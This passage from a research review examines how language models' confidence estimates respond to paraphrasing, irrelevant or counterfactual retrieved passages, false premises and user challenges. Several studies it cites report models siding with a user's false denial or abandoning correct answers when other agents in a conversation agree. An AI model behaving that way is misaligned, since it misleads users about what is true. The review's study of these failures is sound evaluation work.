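| Paraphrases × answers to each | Ratio from chance alone | Ratio, base | Ratio, chat | AUROC, base | AUROC, chat |
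|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | – | – | – | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| 2 × 6 | 17% | 34% | 38% | 0.878 | 0.818 |
| 3 × 4 | 25% | 38% | 41% | 0.881 | 0.828 |
| 4 × 3 | 33% | 44% | 46% | 0.881 | 0.825 |
| 6 × 2 | 50% | 53% | 54% | 0.881 | 0.836 |

The ratios rise down the table mainly because the chance level rises. The chat model has a higher ratio than the base model at every division, as it does on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Cox and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback may make a model more sensitive to wording.

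The evidence for this is limited because it comes from one pair of small models, and because the ratio can rise even if wording has no greater effect. Training on human feedback tends to make a model's answers to one prompt more uniform, which shrinks the variance within wordings and raises the share of variance between them. The base model was also sensitive to wording, with a ratio of 34% where chance would give about 17%.

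### Sampling across paraphrases

If each wording captures only part of the model's uncertainty, it makes sense to spread the samples over several wordings. Doing so raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions, but the base model barely improved. With six answers per TriviaQA question, GPT-3.5's AUROC was 0.790 when all six came from one wording and 0.849 when each came from a different one. Twelve answers to a single wording gave only 0.835, so varying the wording helped more than doubling the number of samples.

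Cox and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, but AUROC measures ranking. Their results show that variation across paraphrases is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, not that confidence matches accuracy more closely.

Raising the sampling temperature also makes answers more varied. The model divides its scores by this temperature before it draws each word, so a high value makes unlikely words more common. This changes the answers, whereas temperature scaling corrects the confidence after the model has chosen its answer. In tests on GPT-3.5, changes in temperature that improved AUROC also lowered accuracy. Paraphrasing improved AUROC without lowering accuracy, and by more than adding irrelevant tokens or changing the general instructions did.

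*What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar advantage on a different task. Gemma-2-27B judged whether a characteristic makes an outcome more or less likely, and statistical prediction models used these judgements as inputs. The predictions had an average AUROC of 0.714 when the uncertainty of each judgement came from its variation across paraphrases, compared with 0.661 when it came from the spread of the token probabilities.

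Averaging confidence over paraphrases doesn't always help. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, 2026) studied a method that returns a set of answer options large enough to include the right one about 90% of the time. They fitted the cut-off for including an option on original questions, using Qwen3-8B, and then reworded the test questions. With token probabilities from one wording, an average of 0.36 options entered or left the set when a question was reworded. With probabilities averaged over six wordings, that average rose to 0.58, and the share of sets that included the right answer fell from 91.4% to 86.1%.

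This is compatible with the gains in AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Whether an option enters a set depends on its score relative to a fixed cut-off, so a general shift in the scores can change many sets. Averaging did help when Xin and colleagues instead used probabilities from a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, reducing the number of changed options from 0.20 to 0.17.

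Repeated sampling can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions three more times. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine original errors in all three new answers, and Claude repeated two of its eight. The team didn't paraphrase the questions, so some of these errors might not have occurred with different wording.

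### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Instead of using variation to estimate confidence, Xia and colleagues measured how much confidence itself varies. Xia and colleagues defined three properties that a readout should have:

- **Robustness**: confidence stays within a small margin ε when the instructions are reworded and the answer keeps its meaning.
- **Stability**: under one prompt, answers with the same meaning receive confidence within ε of each other.
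- **Sensitivity**: under one prompt, answers with different meanings receive confidence more than ε apart.

For question i, let S<sub>i</sub> be the set of prompts whose answers mean the same as the answer to the default prompt, and let c<sub>i,t</sub> be the confidence under prompt t. Robustness over N questions is

$$\text{Robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\text{Std}\left(\{c_{i,t} : t \in S_i\}\right)$$

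where Std is the standard deviation. Stability uses the same formula on repeated answers to one prompt. It takes the largest group of answers with a common meaning, A<sub>i</sub>:

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\text{Std}\left(\{c(y) : y \in A_i\}\right)$$

Sensitivity compares this group with the smallest group, B<sub>i</sub>. Let Δ(A, B) be the average absolute difference in confidence over all pairs of one answer from A and one from B. Then

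$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left|\Delta(A_i, B_i) - \Delta(A_i, A_i)\right|$$

If a model answers "Canberra" three times at 90% and "Sydney" once at 40%, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0, so this question has a sensitivity of 0.5.

None of these formulas uses the right answer, so they are easy to apply, but a readout can do well on all three and still be wrong. One of the models, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, was asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. It stated 100% confidence in the wrong answer, "convex", and 0% in the right one, "concave". Stability and sensitivity were both a perfect 1 for that question.

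### A readout that ignores the answer

Xia and colleagues also calculated stability and sensitivity for their four simulated readouts, including the one that ignores the answer and still has a good ECE and AUROC. They simulated 100,000 questions, each with a difficulty d drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and drew ten answers per question, each with probability 1 − d of being right.

| Simulated readout | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
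|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 − d for every answer to a question | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random 1 or 0, with probability 1 − d of 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The readout that ignores the answer returns 1 − d. It is well calibrated because 80% of answers are right on questions where it returns 80%. Its AUROC is high because right answers come mostly from easy questions. Write c for its confidence. Among right answers, c has density 2c, and among wrong answers a share 2c − c² have confidence below c. The probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one is therefore

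$$\int_0^1 2c\,(2c - c^2)\,dc = \frac{4}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

This readout can help a user decide which questions to leave to the model. But it gives all ten answers to a question the same confidence, so it can't help the user choose among them. If someone replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the confidence would stay the same.

Unchanging confidence is not proof of good confidence. A readout that always returned 0.5 would be perfectly stable and perfectly robust to every paraphrase. For this reason, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also includes tests with changed evidence. Ordinary paraphrases had little effect on its confidence estimates, and new evidence moved them in the expected direction. However, changing the order of the evidence also moved the estimates, when it should have had no effect. Training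 that penalises differences in confidence between paraphrases faces the same problem, since a constant readout would incur no penalty.

Confidence that varies between answers is not necessarily good either. The random readout has a sensitivity of 0.18, although its differences between answers are pure noise, which only its low stability shows.

### Ten methods on eleven models

Xia and colleagues tested ten readouts on 11 models, using four sets of factual questions. The models of known size had 7 to 123 billion parameters. The team ran only five readouts on GPT-4o, whose size is unknown, because they had limited access to it. To test robustness, they kept each question fixed and tried ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They left out sampling agreement because their measures already require several answers.

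The table shows averages over the models for six readouts on PopQA, a set of questions on which the models were often wrong.

| Readout | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Token probability, rescaled | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
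| SAPLMA | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. SAPLMA and P(IK) are small classifiers trained on the model's internal states. SAPLMA uses the state at the end of the answer, and P(IK) uses the state at the end of the question, before the model answers.

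P(IK) is a real counterpart of the simulated readout. It has good ECE and AUROC, but it cannot change with the answer. Verbal confidence is highly robust but has an ECE of 0.61, so the models gave similar, badly calibrated confidence scores however the instruction was worded.

Robustness and sensitivity can also change when the probabilities are rescaled, even if the ranking of the answers becomes no more reliable. Platt scaling, which fits a scale and a shift to the token probabilities, left AUROC at 0.84 but squeezed the probabilities closer together. This raised robustness from 0.95 to 0.99 and cut sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04.

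High averages can also hide large changes on single questions. On a question about titanium, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% five times. Its verbal confidence still scored 0.99 for robustness on the set containing this question. Larger models did slightly better on all three measures, though the trend varied between readouts and model families.

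### Fixed answers and changing answers

Cox and colleagues found that wording matters, while Xia and colleagues found most readouts robust to it. The two results are compatible because the studies tested different changes. Cox and colleagues reworded the question and measured the resulting changes in the answer. Xia and colleagues reworded only the instruction and discarded any answer whose meaning had changed. On average they kept 88% of the prompts per question on TriviaQA but 64% on PopQA. The model was probably least certain in the discarded cases, and the robustness scores provide little evidence about them.

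If a new wording leaves the answer the same, any change in confidence is measurement error, because the answer's correctness hasn't changed. But a fall in confidence is appropriate when the new wording turns a right answer at 90% into a wrong one at 50%.

Meyer and colleagues isolated such errors by keeping 99 answers fixed and asking for confidence in different ways. In one version, they paraphrased the request. In another, they asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from one.

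| Study | Reworded text | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Question | Free to change | Answers vary more between wordings than chance explains |
| Xia and colleagues | Instruction for answering | Kept if its meaning is the same | Robustness of verbal confidence 0.986 |
| Xia and colleagues | Request for confidence | Already given | Robustness of verbal confidence 0.913 |
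| Meyer and colleagues | Request for confidence | Fixed | Average change of 0.043 to 0.084 |
| Kim and Kang | Prompt before the answer | Fixed | Average token probability between 0.149 and 0.732 |

Verbal confidence thus varies much less when the instruction for answering changes than when the request for confidence does. The robustness scores correspond to average standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.087, respectively. Part of the larger deviation comes from changes in format, since some requests were for a number and others for a phrase such as "Highly Likely".

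In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold solely because the request changed. These rates are rough because they represent only four to nine answers. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, *Look It Up* (2025) reports a more reassuring figure, a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 between the confidence each model stated under two equivalent requests on 100 questions. But a uniform shift doesn't affect correlation. If one request made every number ten points lower, the correlation would be perfect and many answers could still fall below a threshold.

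Token probability looks robust in Xia and colleagues' tests and fragile in Kim and Kang's. The size of the prompt change helps explain this difference, but holding the answer fixed does not. Xia and colleagues compared similar instructions that all asked for a short answer, and they measured each answer under the prompt that had produced it. Kim and Kang compared a bare question with a full set of instructions, and the bare question had not produced the answer. When they changed the prompt in steps, most of the effect came from adding an instruction and little came from moving the place where the answer starts.

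Kim and Kang also supplied answers for the models to rate. A right answer received only 0.056 more stated confidence than a plausible wrong one. Writing a right answer in its standard form instead of another accepted form raised confidence by 0.114, about twice as much. An attacker could use this dependence on wording to change stated confidence. Even without an attacker, a confidence threshold chosen under one prompt may accept different answers under another, so developers need to retest it whenever they change the prompt.

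## Irrelevant and contradictory text in the context

Many systems add text to the prompt that the user didn't write. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question, and the system adds the closest matches to the prompt. Some retrievers, such as BM25, score passages by the words they share with the question, while others, such as Contriever, compare embeddings. Both methods measure resemblance, so they can return a passage on the right subject that is false or doesn't contain the answer.

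### Four kinds of passage

Liu and colleagues classify passages by their relation to the right answer. The table applies their scheme to the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Supports the right answer | Parliament moved to Canberra, the new capital, in 1927. |
| Counterfactual | Supports a wrong answer | Sydney has been Australia's capital since 1901. |
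| Related but unhelpful | Shares a subject with the question but doesn't answer it | Australia has six states. |
| Irrelevant | Has no connection with the question | Sourdough bread rises slowly. |

Early research on irrelevant and contradictory text measured its effect on accuracy. Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that added sentences could mislead reading-comprehension systems, and Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that irrelevant details in arithmetic problems distract large language models. According to *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, later studies found that the harm depends on how the text relates to the question, and that some off-topic documents help. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), models easily separated the evidence from passages that belonged to other questions, but had more trouble with generated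 counterfactual passages, which asserted a plausible wrong answer.

### How confidence should respond to a passage

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) proposes five conditions for a good readout. Each compares the model's uncertainty with and without a passage, assuming the passage is true.

| Answer with the passage | What the passage does | Uncertainty should |
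|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Supports the answer | Fall |
| Unchanged | Contradicts the answer | Rise |
| Unchanged | Neither | Stay about the same |
| Changed | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old | Fall |
| Changed | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new | Rise |

They tested readouts based on token probabilities and on sampling, and found that these generally met only two of the five conditions.

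The conditions are less clear when a passage may be false. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 70% and Sydney 30%, and then reads a passage that names Sydney. If such passages name the right city with probability r and the other city the rest of the time, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{Sydney} \mid \text{passage}) = \frac{0.3\,r}{0.3\,r + 0.7\,(1-r)}$$

This is 79% if r is 0.9, 50% if r is 0.7 and 30% if r is 0.5. A model whose documents are usually reliable should therefore become fairly confident in Sydney, even though that answer is wrong here. High confidence after a single false passage partly results from trusting documents that are normally right.

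When two passages contradict each other, the model can infer that at least one is false. If one names Canberra and the other Sydney, and both are equally reliable, they cancel out and the model should return to its original 70% confidence in Canberra. Liu and colleagues adopt a similar rule, which they later use in training: when passages conflict, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given without them.

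### Ordinary retrieval

Liu and colleagues measured verbal confidence in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each question, a retriever supplied three passages from Wikipedia. Averaged over four sets of questions, ECE was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the retriever. It was lower, 0.17 to 0.27, on StrategyQA, where the answer is yes or no and a guess is right about half the time. On Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions, it reached 0.76. In a further test with five passages, no prompt style brought any model's average ECE below 0.4.

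Retrieval itself did not cause this miscalibration. Without any passages, the same models had an average ECE of 0.54 to 0.68, and adding retrieved passages under the same kind of prompt lowered it by 0.06 to 0.16, probably because some passages contained the answer and so raised accuracy closer to the models' already high confidence.

The benefit of search also varies with the subject. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, found that web search helped with questions about the economy and sport, but often had no effect or did harm on questions about politics or about science and technology.

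### Adding passages to a supporting one

To find out which kinds of passages are harmful, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a supporting passage, either alone or with two extra passages of a single kind. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the extra passages. The table averages the results over the four question sets and three positions of the supporting passage.

| Passages | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | AUROC |
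|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| With two irrelevant | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| With two related | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| With two counterfactual | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

With counterfactual passages in the context, average confidence stayed about the same but ECE rose by roughly 0.4, so most of that rise must come from lower accuracy. AUROC fell to about 0.5, meaning stated confidence no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

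In one example, the question is which planet a character in *The Simpsons* comes from. The supporting passage names Rigel VII, and two counterfactual passages name Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama chose Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence, although its explanation mentioned that the passages conflicted.

Related and irrelevant passages increased ECE far less, but they raised average confidence even though they contained no evidence for any answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models become overconfident simply because there is more text. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for AI agents that search the web. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search returns results whether or not they are useful, so an agent may become more confident after finding text that doesn't answer the question. Both explanations are plausible, but neither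 has direct evidence from inside the models.

Liu and colleagues also summarise the changes on two of the question sets, Natural Questions and Bamboogle:

| Measure | Added passages | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Counterfactual | +31.6 | +35.1 |
| AUROC | Counterfactual | −9.1 | −16.1 |
| AUROC | Related | −4.6 | −10.7 |
| AUROC | Irrelevant | −8.6 | −15.7 |

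These numbers appear as percentages, but the ECE figures have to be percentage points, because ECE on these two sets rose from about 0.11 to between 0.42 and 0.45, a relative increase of around 300%. The AUROC figures are probably points as well, though they match the detailed results less closely. The summary also suggests that irrelevant passages harm ranking more than related ones do. In the averages over all four sets, that is true of Llama but not of the DeepSeek model.

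### When no passage supports the answer

With only irrelevant passages, Llama's average ECE was 0.273 and its AUROC was 0.738, higher than when a supporting passage was also present. On the three sets without yes-or-no questions, ECE was between 0.23 and 0.29, compared with 0.52 to 0.80 with no passages. Irrelevant passages can hardly have made the answers more accurate, so ECE was probably lower because the model was less confident. The comparison is rough because the prompts may have differed.

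Adding text therefore doesn't always make a model more confident. A model may become cautious when none of the text in its prompt is relevant to the question, but overconfident when some of it is. This would fit the earlier result from Li and colleagues, whose models stayed confident when an unhelpful paragraph replaced only the last of the three paragraphs they needed.

The ECE was 0.258 with related passages alone and 0.777 with counterfactual passages alone. The AUROC with counterfactual passages alone was 0.416, which means wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones.

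### Misleading passages and the most certain tokens

Misleading text can also make a model's token scores look more certain. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) asked three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters the same questions with no context, with a correct passage and with a misleading one written by GPT-4.1 mini. They sampled 15 answers in each condition. They classed the answers to a question as mostly right if more than 60% were correct, and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

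The most informative questions are those that a model got mostly right without context and mostly wrong with the misleading passage. Uncertainty should have risen on these questions because the passage contradicted the model's existing knowledge, but its distribution narrowed for all three models and generally moved lower. The effect was strongest for Gemma3-12B and weakest for Fanar1-9B, a model focused on Arabic.

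*Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* reaches the same conclusion, but its abstract describes these experiments in nearly the same words, so it is not independent evidence.

The result is harder to interpret because the prompt in the tests with passages told the models to answer strictly from the sources. A model that repeats a false passage with high certainty may be correctly reporting what the passage says, but a user would take the certainty to mean that the claim is true.

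The uncertainty measure is also unusual. It takes the K highest raw scores for a token, a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>K</sub>, and computes

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

This measure, unlike a probability, depends on the size of the scores. With two scores of 20 and 10, the measure is 2/32, or 0.063. Adding 10 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the measure to 2/52, or 0.038. A misleading passage could therefore reduce this form of uncertainty without making the chosen token more probable. Zhou and colleagues also averaged the measure over only the most certain tokens in each answer.

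### Uncertainty that rises with more distractors

A different measure gives the opposite result. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, gave models between zero and ten hard distractors, texts that resemble the question but don't help to answer it. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of each token,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where p<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the k-th most likely token, using the ten most likely. Two options at 90% and 10% give an entropy of 0.33, and two at 50% give 0.69. The team scored each output by its ten highest token entropies, and this score rose steadily as they added distractors.

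Accuracy also fell in the main experiment, which used 11 sets of tasks, so a rise in uncertainty is the right response. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 with hard distractors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the largest relative drop, about 80%, from 32.4 to 6.3. These averages are harmonic means, which give great weight to very low scores. The same model's ordinary mean fell 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. Entropy isn't a probability of being correct, so the experiment can't show whether confidence fell as much as it should have.

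One explanation for the conflict with the other two studies is that each team examined a different part of the output.

| Study | Readout | Added text | Apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Stated confidence | Two related or irrelevant passages | Rises |
| Liu and colleagues | Stated confidence | Two counterfactual passages | About level |
| Zhou and colleagues | Raw scores of the most certain tokens | One misleading passage | Generally rises |
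| Lee and colleagues | Entropy of the ten most uncertain tokens | Up to ten hard distractors | Falls |

All of these results could hold for the same output. A model might be uncertain about the next token at several points in its reasoning, then assign a probability near 1 to the name in its answer and state 90% confidence. Contrasting verbal confidence with token measures is therefore too simple, because token measures also depend on which tokens they include.

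Longer outputs may exaggerate the rise in entropy. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text have an entropy of 1.5 and the rest have 0.1. A text of 500 tokens has five uncertain ones, so its ten highest entropies average 0.8. A text of 1,500 tokens has 15, so the average is 1.5, although the model is no less certain per token. Lee and colleagues found that models reason at greater length when a distractor is more similar to the question. If adding distractors has the same effect, some of the rise comes from length alone.

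The kind of distractor explains less of the difference between the two experiments' results. For the reasoning tasks, Lee and colleagues required that their hard distractors neither change nor reveal the right answer, so these most resemble the related passages that raised stated confidence in the other experiment. The experiments differ more in the amount of text. Most of Lee and colleagues' distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens, while the question and three passages in Liu and colleagues' training data averaged about 650 tokens in total.

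Whether the context includes a supporting passage may also matter. The mathematics and science questions in *Lost in the Noise* contain the information needed to answer them, so there is no separate supporting passage that could raise the model's confidence. The difference in how confidence was measured is still the most likely explanation, but a proper test would measure both stated confidence and token entropy on the same answers, which neither team did.

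Token-based measures are not generally reliable under noise. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) turned open questions into multiple-choice ones and used the probabilities of the options to build sets likely to contain the right answer, where a smaller set indicates more certainty. Across eight RAG methods, higher accuracy usually came with smaller sets, but this relationship did not hold when retrieval was noisy.

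### Irrelevant text and questions about pictures

Irrelevant text can also push a model towards one particular answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, studied multimodal models, which take images as well as text. The models answered yes-or-no questions about a picture, with or without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. For each question, the team calculated the margin

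$$m = \ln P(\text{yes}) - \ln P(\text{no})$$

A positive margin means "yes", and a larger distance from zero means higher confidence. The margin with the passage, m<sub>c</sub>, was close to a linear function of the margin without it, m<sub>0</sub>:

$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a test of whether objects are present in a picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. The line explained 90% of the variance on POPE and 74% to 83% on the other three benchmarks. The table applies the POPE values to four invented answers, with confidence as a share of the two options.

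| Without the passage | m<sub>0</sub> | m<sub>c</sub> | With the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, 95% | 3.0 | 0.60 | Yes, 65% |
| Yes, 82% | 1.5 | −0.23 | No, 56% |
| No, 62% | −0.5 | −1.33 | No, 79% |
| No, 95% | −3.0 | −2.70 | No, 94% |

The same irrelevant passage can thus lower confidence in one answer and raise it in another. An answer changes from "yes" to "no" if m<sub>0</sub> lies between 0 and −b/a, which is 1.91 here, or 87% confidence. The shift in average confidence depends on how many answers of each type the test contains, so it can be small even when confidence rises sharply in some answers and falls sharply in others.

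In most cases the models answered "yes" less often when the passage was present, although LLaVA did so more often on one benchmark, GQA. Most of the changed answers had small margins, as the formula implies. *CaliDist* (2026) deliberately adds distractors and uses the resulting changes in answers to measure confidence.

Some models changed their answers much more often when a sentence introduced the irrelevant passage as a caption possibly related to the picture. On the MME benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4.3% of its answers when the passage appeared without this introduction and 42.0% when an equally irrelevant passage appeared with it.

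Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from attention. A model's attention weights add up to one, so new text takes some of the weight away from the picture and the question. If a share a remains on the original input and the added text by itself favours a margin m<sub>t</sub>, then

$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + (1 - a)\,m_t$$

On this account, the irrelevant text would take 45% of the weight for LLaVA on POPE and pull the answer towards a margin of −2.3, or 91% confidence in "no". The account is a simplification, because real models have many layers and the added text can change how they process the original input. In the experiments, as the account implies, the slope a was highest when the added text agreed with the right answer, lower when it was irrelevant and lowest when it contradicted the right answer.

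### Correcting the shift

If a and b are known, subtracting b and dividing by a gives an estimate of the original margin. The team fitted both numbers on part of each benchmark and applied the correction to LLaVA's answers on the rest.

| Benchmark | Accuracy lost to the text (points) | Accuracy regained by the correction (points) | Changed answers, before → after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
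| POPE | 8.1 | 6.6 | 16.6 → 6.1 |
| AMBER | 7.8 | 4.8 | 29.2 → 13.6 |
| MME | 10.2 | 8.0 | 30.2 → 12.6 |
| GQA | 4.0 | 3.1 | 36.3 → 14.8 |

The correction recovered between 62% and 81% of the lost accuracy. Unlike temperature scaling, subtracting b can turn a "no" back into a "yes". Values of a and b fitted on POPE worked almost as well on the other three benchmarks, so the shift seems to depend more on the model than on the questions.

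The method is more useful for diagnosis than as a defence. Fitting it requires answers to the same questions with and without the irrelevant text, and a system that could already identify that text could delete it instead. Applying the correction to a helpful passage would remove some of its legitimate influence. The fitted values also vary with the kind of text and its wording. In more realistic question answering with irrelevant text, the line explained between 58% and 92% of the variance. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and answer changes, so the calibration of the corrected margins is unknown.

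## False premises, asserted answers and repeated disagreement

False claims in a prompt can come from users as well as from retrieved passages. A user can ask a question that assumes something false, assert a wrong answer before the model replies, or dispute an answer the model has already given.

| Input | Example | What confidence should do |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | A user asks in what year Sydney became Australia's capital. | Stay near zero for every year, and be high for a reply that corrects the premise |
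| Asserted answer | A user says that Sydney is the capital and asks the model to agree or disagree. | Move towards Sydney, by an amount that depends on how reliable the user is |
| Challenge | The model answers "Canberra", and the user replies that it is Sydney. | Fall by the same amount as if the user had spoken first, and stay there if the user only repeats the claim |

### How far confidence should move

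An answer to a question with a premise can be right only if the premise is true:

$$P(\text{answer right}) = P(\text{premise true}) \times P(\text{answer right} \mid \text{premise true})$$

If a model gives a 5% chance that Sydney was ever Australia's capital, and would be 90% sure of the year if it was, its confidence in that year should be 4.5%.

For a challenge, suppose a question has two options and the model has confidence p in Canberra. A challenger who is right with probability r chooses Sydney. Bayes' rule, which the previous section applied to retrieved passages, gives

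$$P(\text{Canberra} \mid \text{challenge}) = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)\,r}$$

If the model is 80% confident in its answer (p) and the challenger is right 70% of the time (r), the model's confidence should fall to 0.24/0.38, or 63%, and it should keep its answer. A challenger who is right half the time should have no effect, one who is right 80% of the time should lower confidence to 50%, and one who is right 90% of the time should lower it to 31%. The model should switch answers only if r is greater than p. If the first challenger had agreed with the model, its confidence should have risen to 90%.

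A second, independent challenger with 70% reliability would lower confidence from 63% to 42%. The same person repeating the claim, or stating it more forcefully, adds no evidence. A user who only asks whether the model is sure can also provide evidence, even without naming an alternative. If users question 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, being questioned should lower the model's confidence from 80% to 57%.

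### Questions with false premises

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether models become less confident when a question has a false premise. Five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered 500 ordinary questions and 500 with false premises, all from Reddit users. AUROC here measures how well a signal separates the two kinds of question.

| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
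|---|---|
| Average token log-probability of the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| The model's estimate that it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| The model's judgement of whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.69–0.73 |

The models were about as confident in their answers to questions with false premises as in their answers to questions with sound ones. Asking them directly about the premise did little to distinguish the two. When asked, Qwen2.5-7B gave sound premises an average score of 0.93 and false ones 0.84. The models' internal states contained more information about the premise than any of the output signals did.

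The answers were long explanations, and their token probabilities partly reflect how predictable the wording is. The first row therefore shows that this readout gives no warning of a false premise, but is weaker evidence of whether the models accepted it. The result also depends on the kind of premise. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about invented countries, token probability distinguished those questions from ones about real countries with an AUROC of 0.90, because unfamiliar names lowered the model's token probabilities.

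Verbal confidence can fail as well. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small on-device language model that Apple provides to app developers. Given 110 false-premise questions, the model declined to answer or corrected the premise in 30.9%. It answered the other 69.1%, each time with a stated confidence of at least 80%. It wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so it did treat the two groups differently, though far too little.

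A confidence threshold could not have caught the model's confident answers to false-premise questions. On ordinary factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8% and ranked correct answers above incorrect ones at about the rate of chance (AUROC 0.47). Three other small models gave confident answers to fewer false-premise questions, between 7.3% and 26.4%, but the comparison doesn't show whether they declined more often or stated lower confidence. Their confidence also ranked ordinary answers at about chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52.

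Accuracy also depends on how strongly a question presupposes a false claim. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) compares five levels of presupposition. Accuracy on false claims fell from 72.7% at the weakest level to 15.5% at the strongest for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B without reasoning, and from 78.9% to 52.9% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning. These figures measure only accuracy, but confidence should fall with accuracy.

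### Claims made before the model answers

*AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) tested seven models on 2,000 true factual claims. The user said the claim was correct, said it was incorrect, or said they didn't know. The model then agreed or disagreed with the claim and stated its confidence. The test measures calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps extra weight.

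For every model, this error was lowest when the user affirmed the claim, higher when the user was neutral and highest when the user denied it. The gap between affirmed and denied claims was about 15 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 68 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design. Every claim is true, so a model that always agrees with the user is always right when the user affirms a claim and always wrong when the user denies it. If the model stated 90% confidence each time, its calibration error would be 10 points in the first case and 90 in the second. If the claims were false, the error could instead be larger when the user affirms them. The results are good evidence that confidence didn't fall enough when a false denial lowered accuracy, but poor evidence that a user's agreement makes a model better at judging its own reliability.

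Confidence in the neutral condition gave some indication of which verdicts a model would keep. O3-mini's confidence averaged about 89% on verdicts it later kept and 71% on those it changed. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the difference was only three points, and for GPT-4o-mini it was reversed, with about 71% on the verdicts it kept and 76% on those it changed.

### Facts that a model knows in isolation

Agreement across samples can also be a poor predictor of whether a model will keep its answer under pressure. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 runs, then added misleading context, and accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when other agents in the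 conversation agreed on that name.

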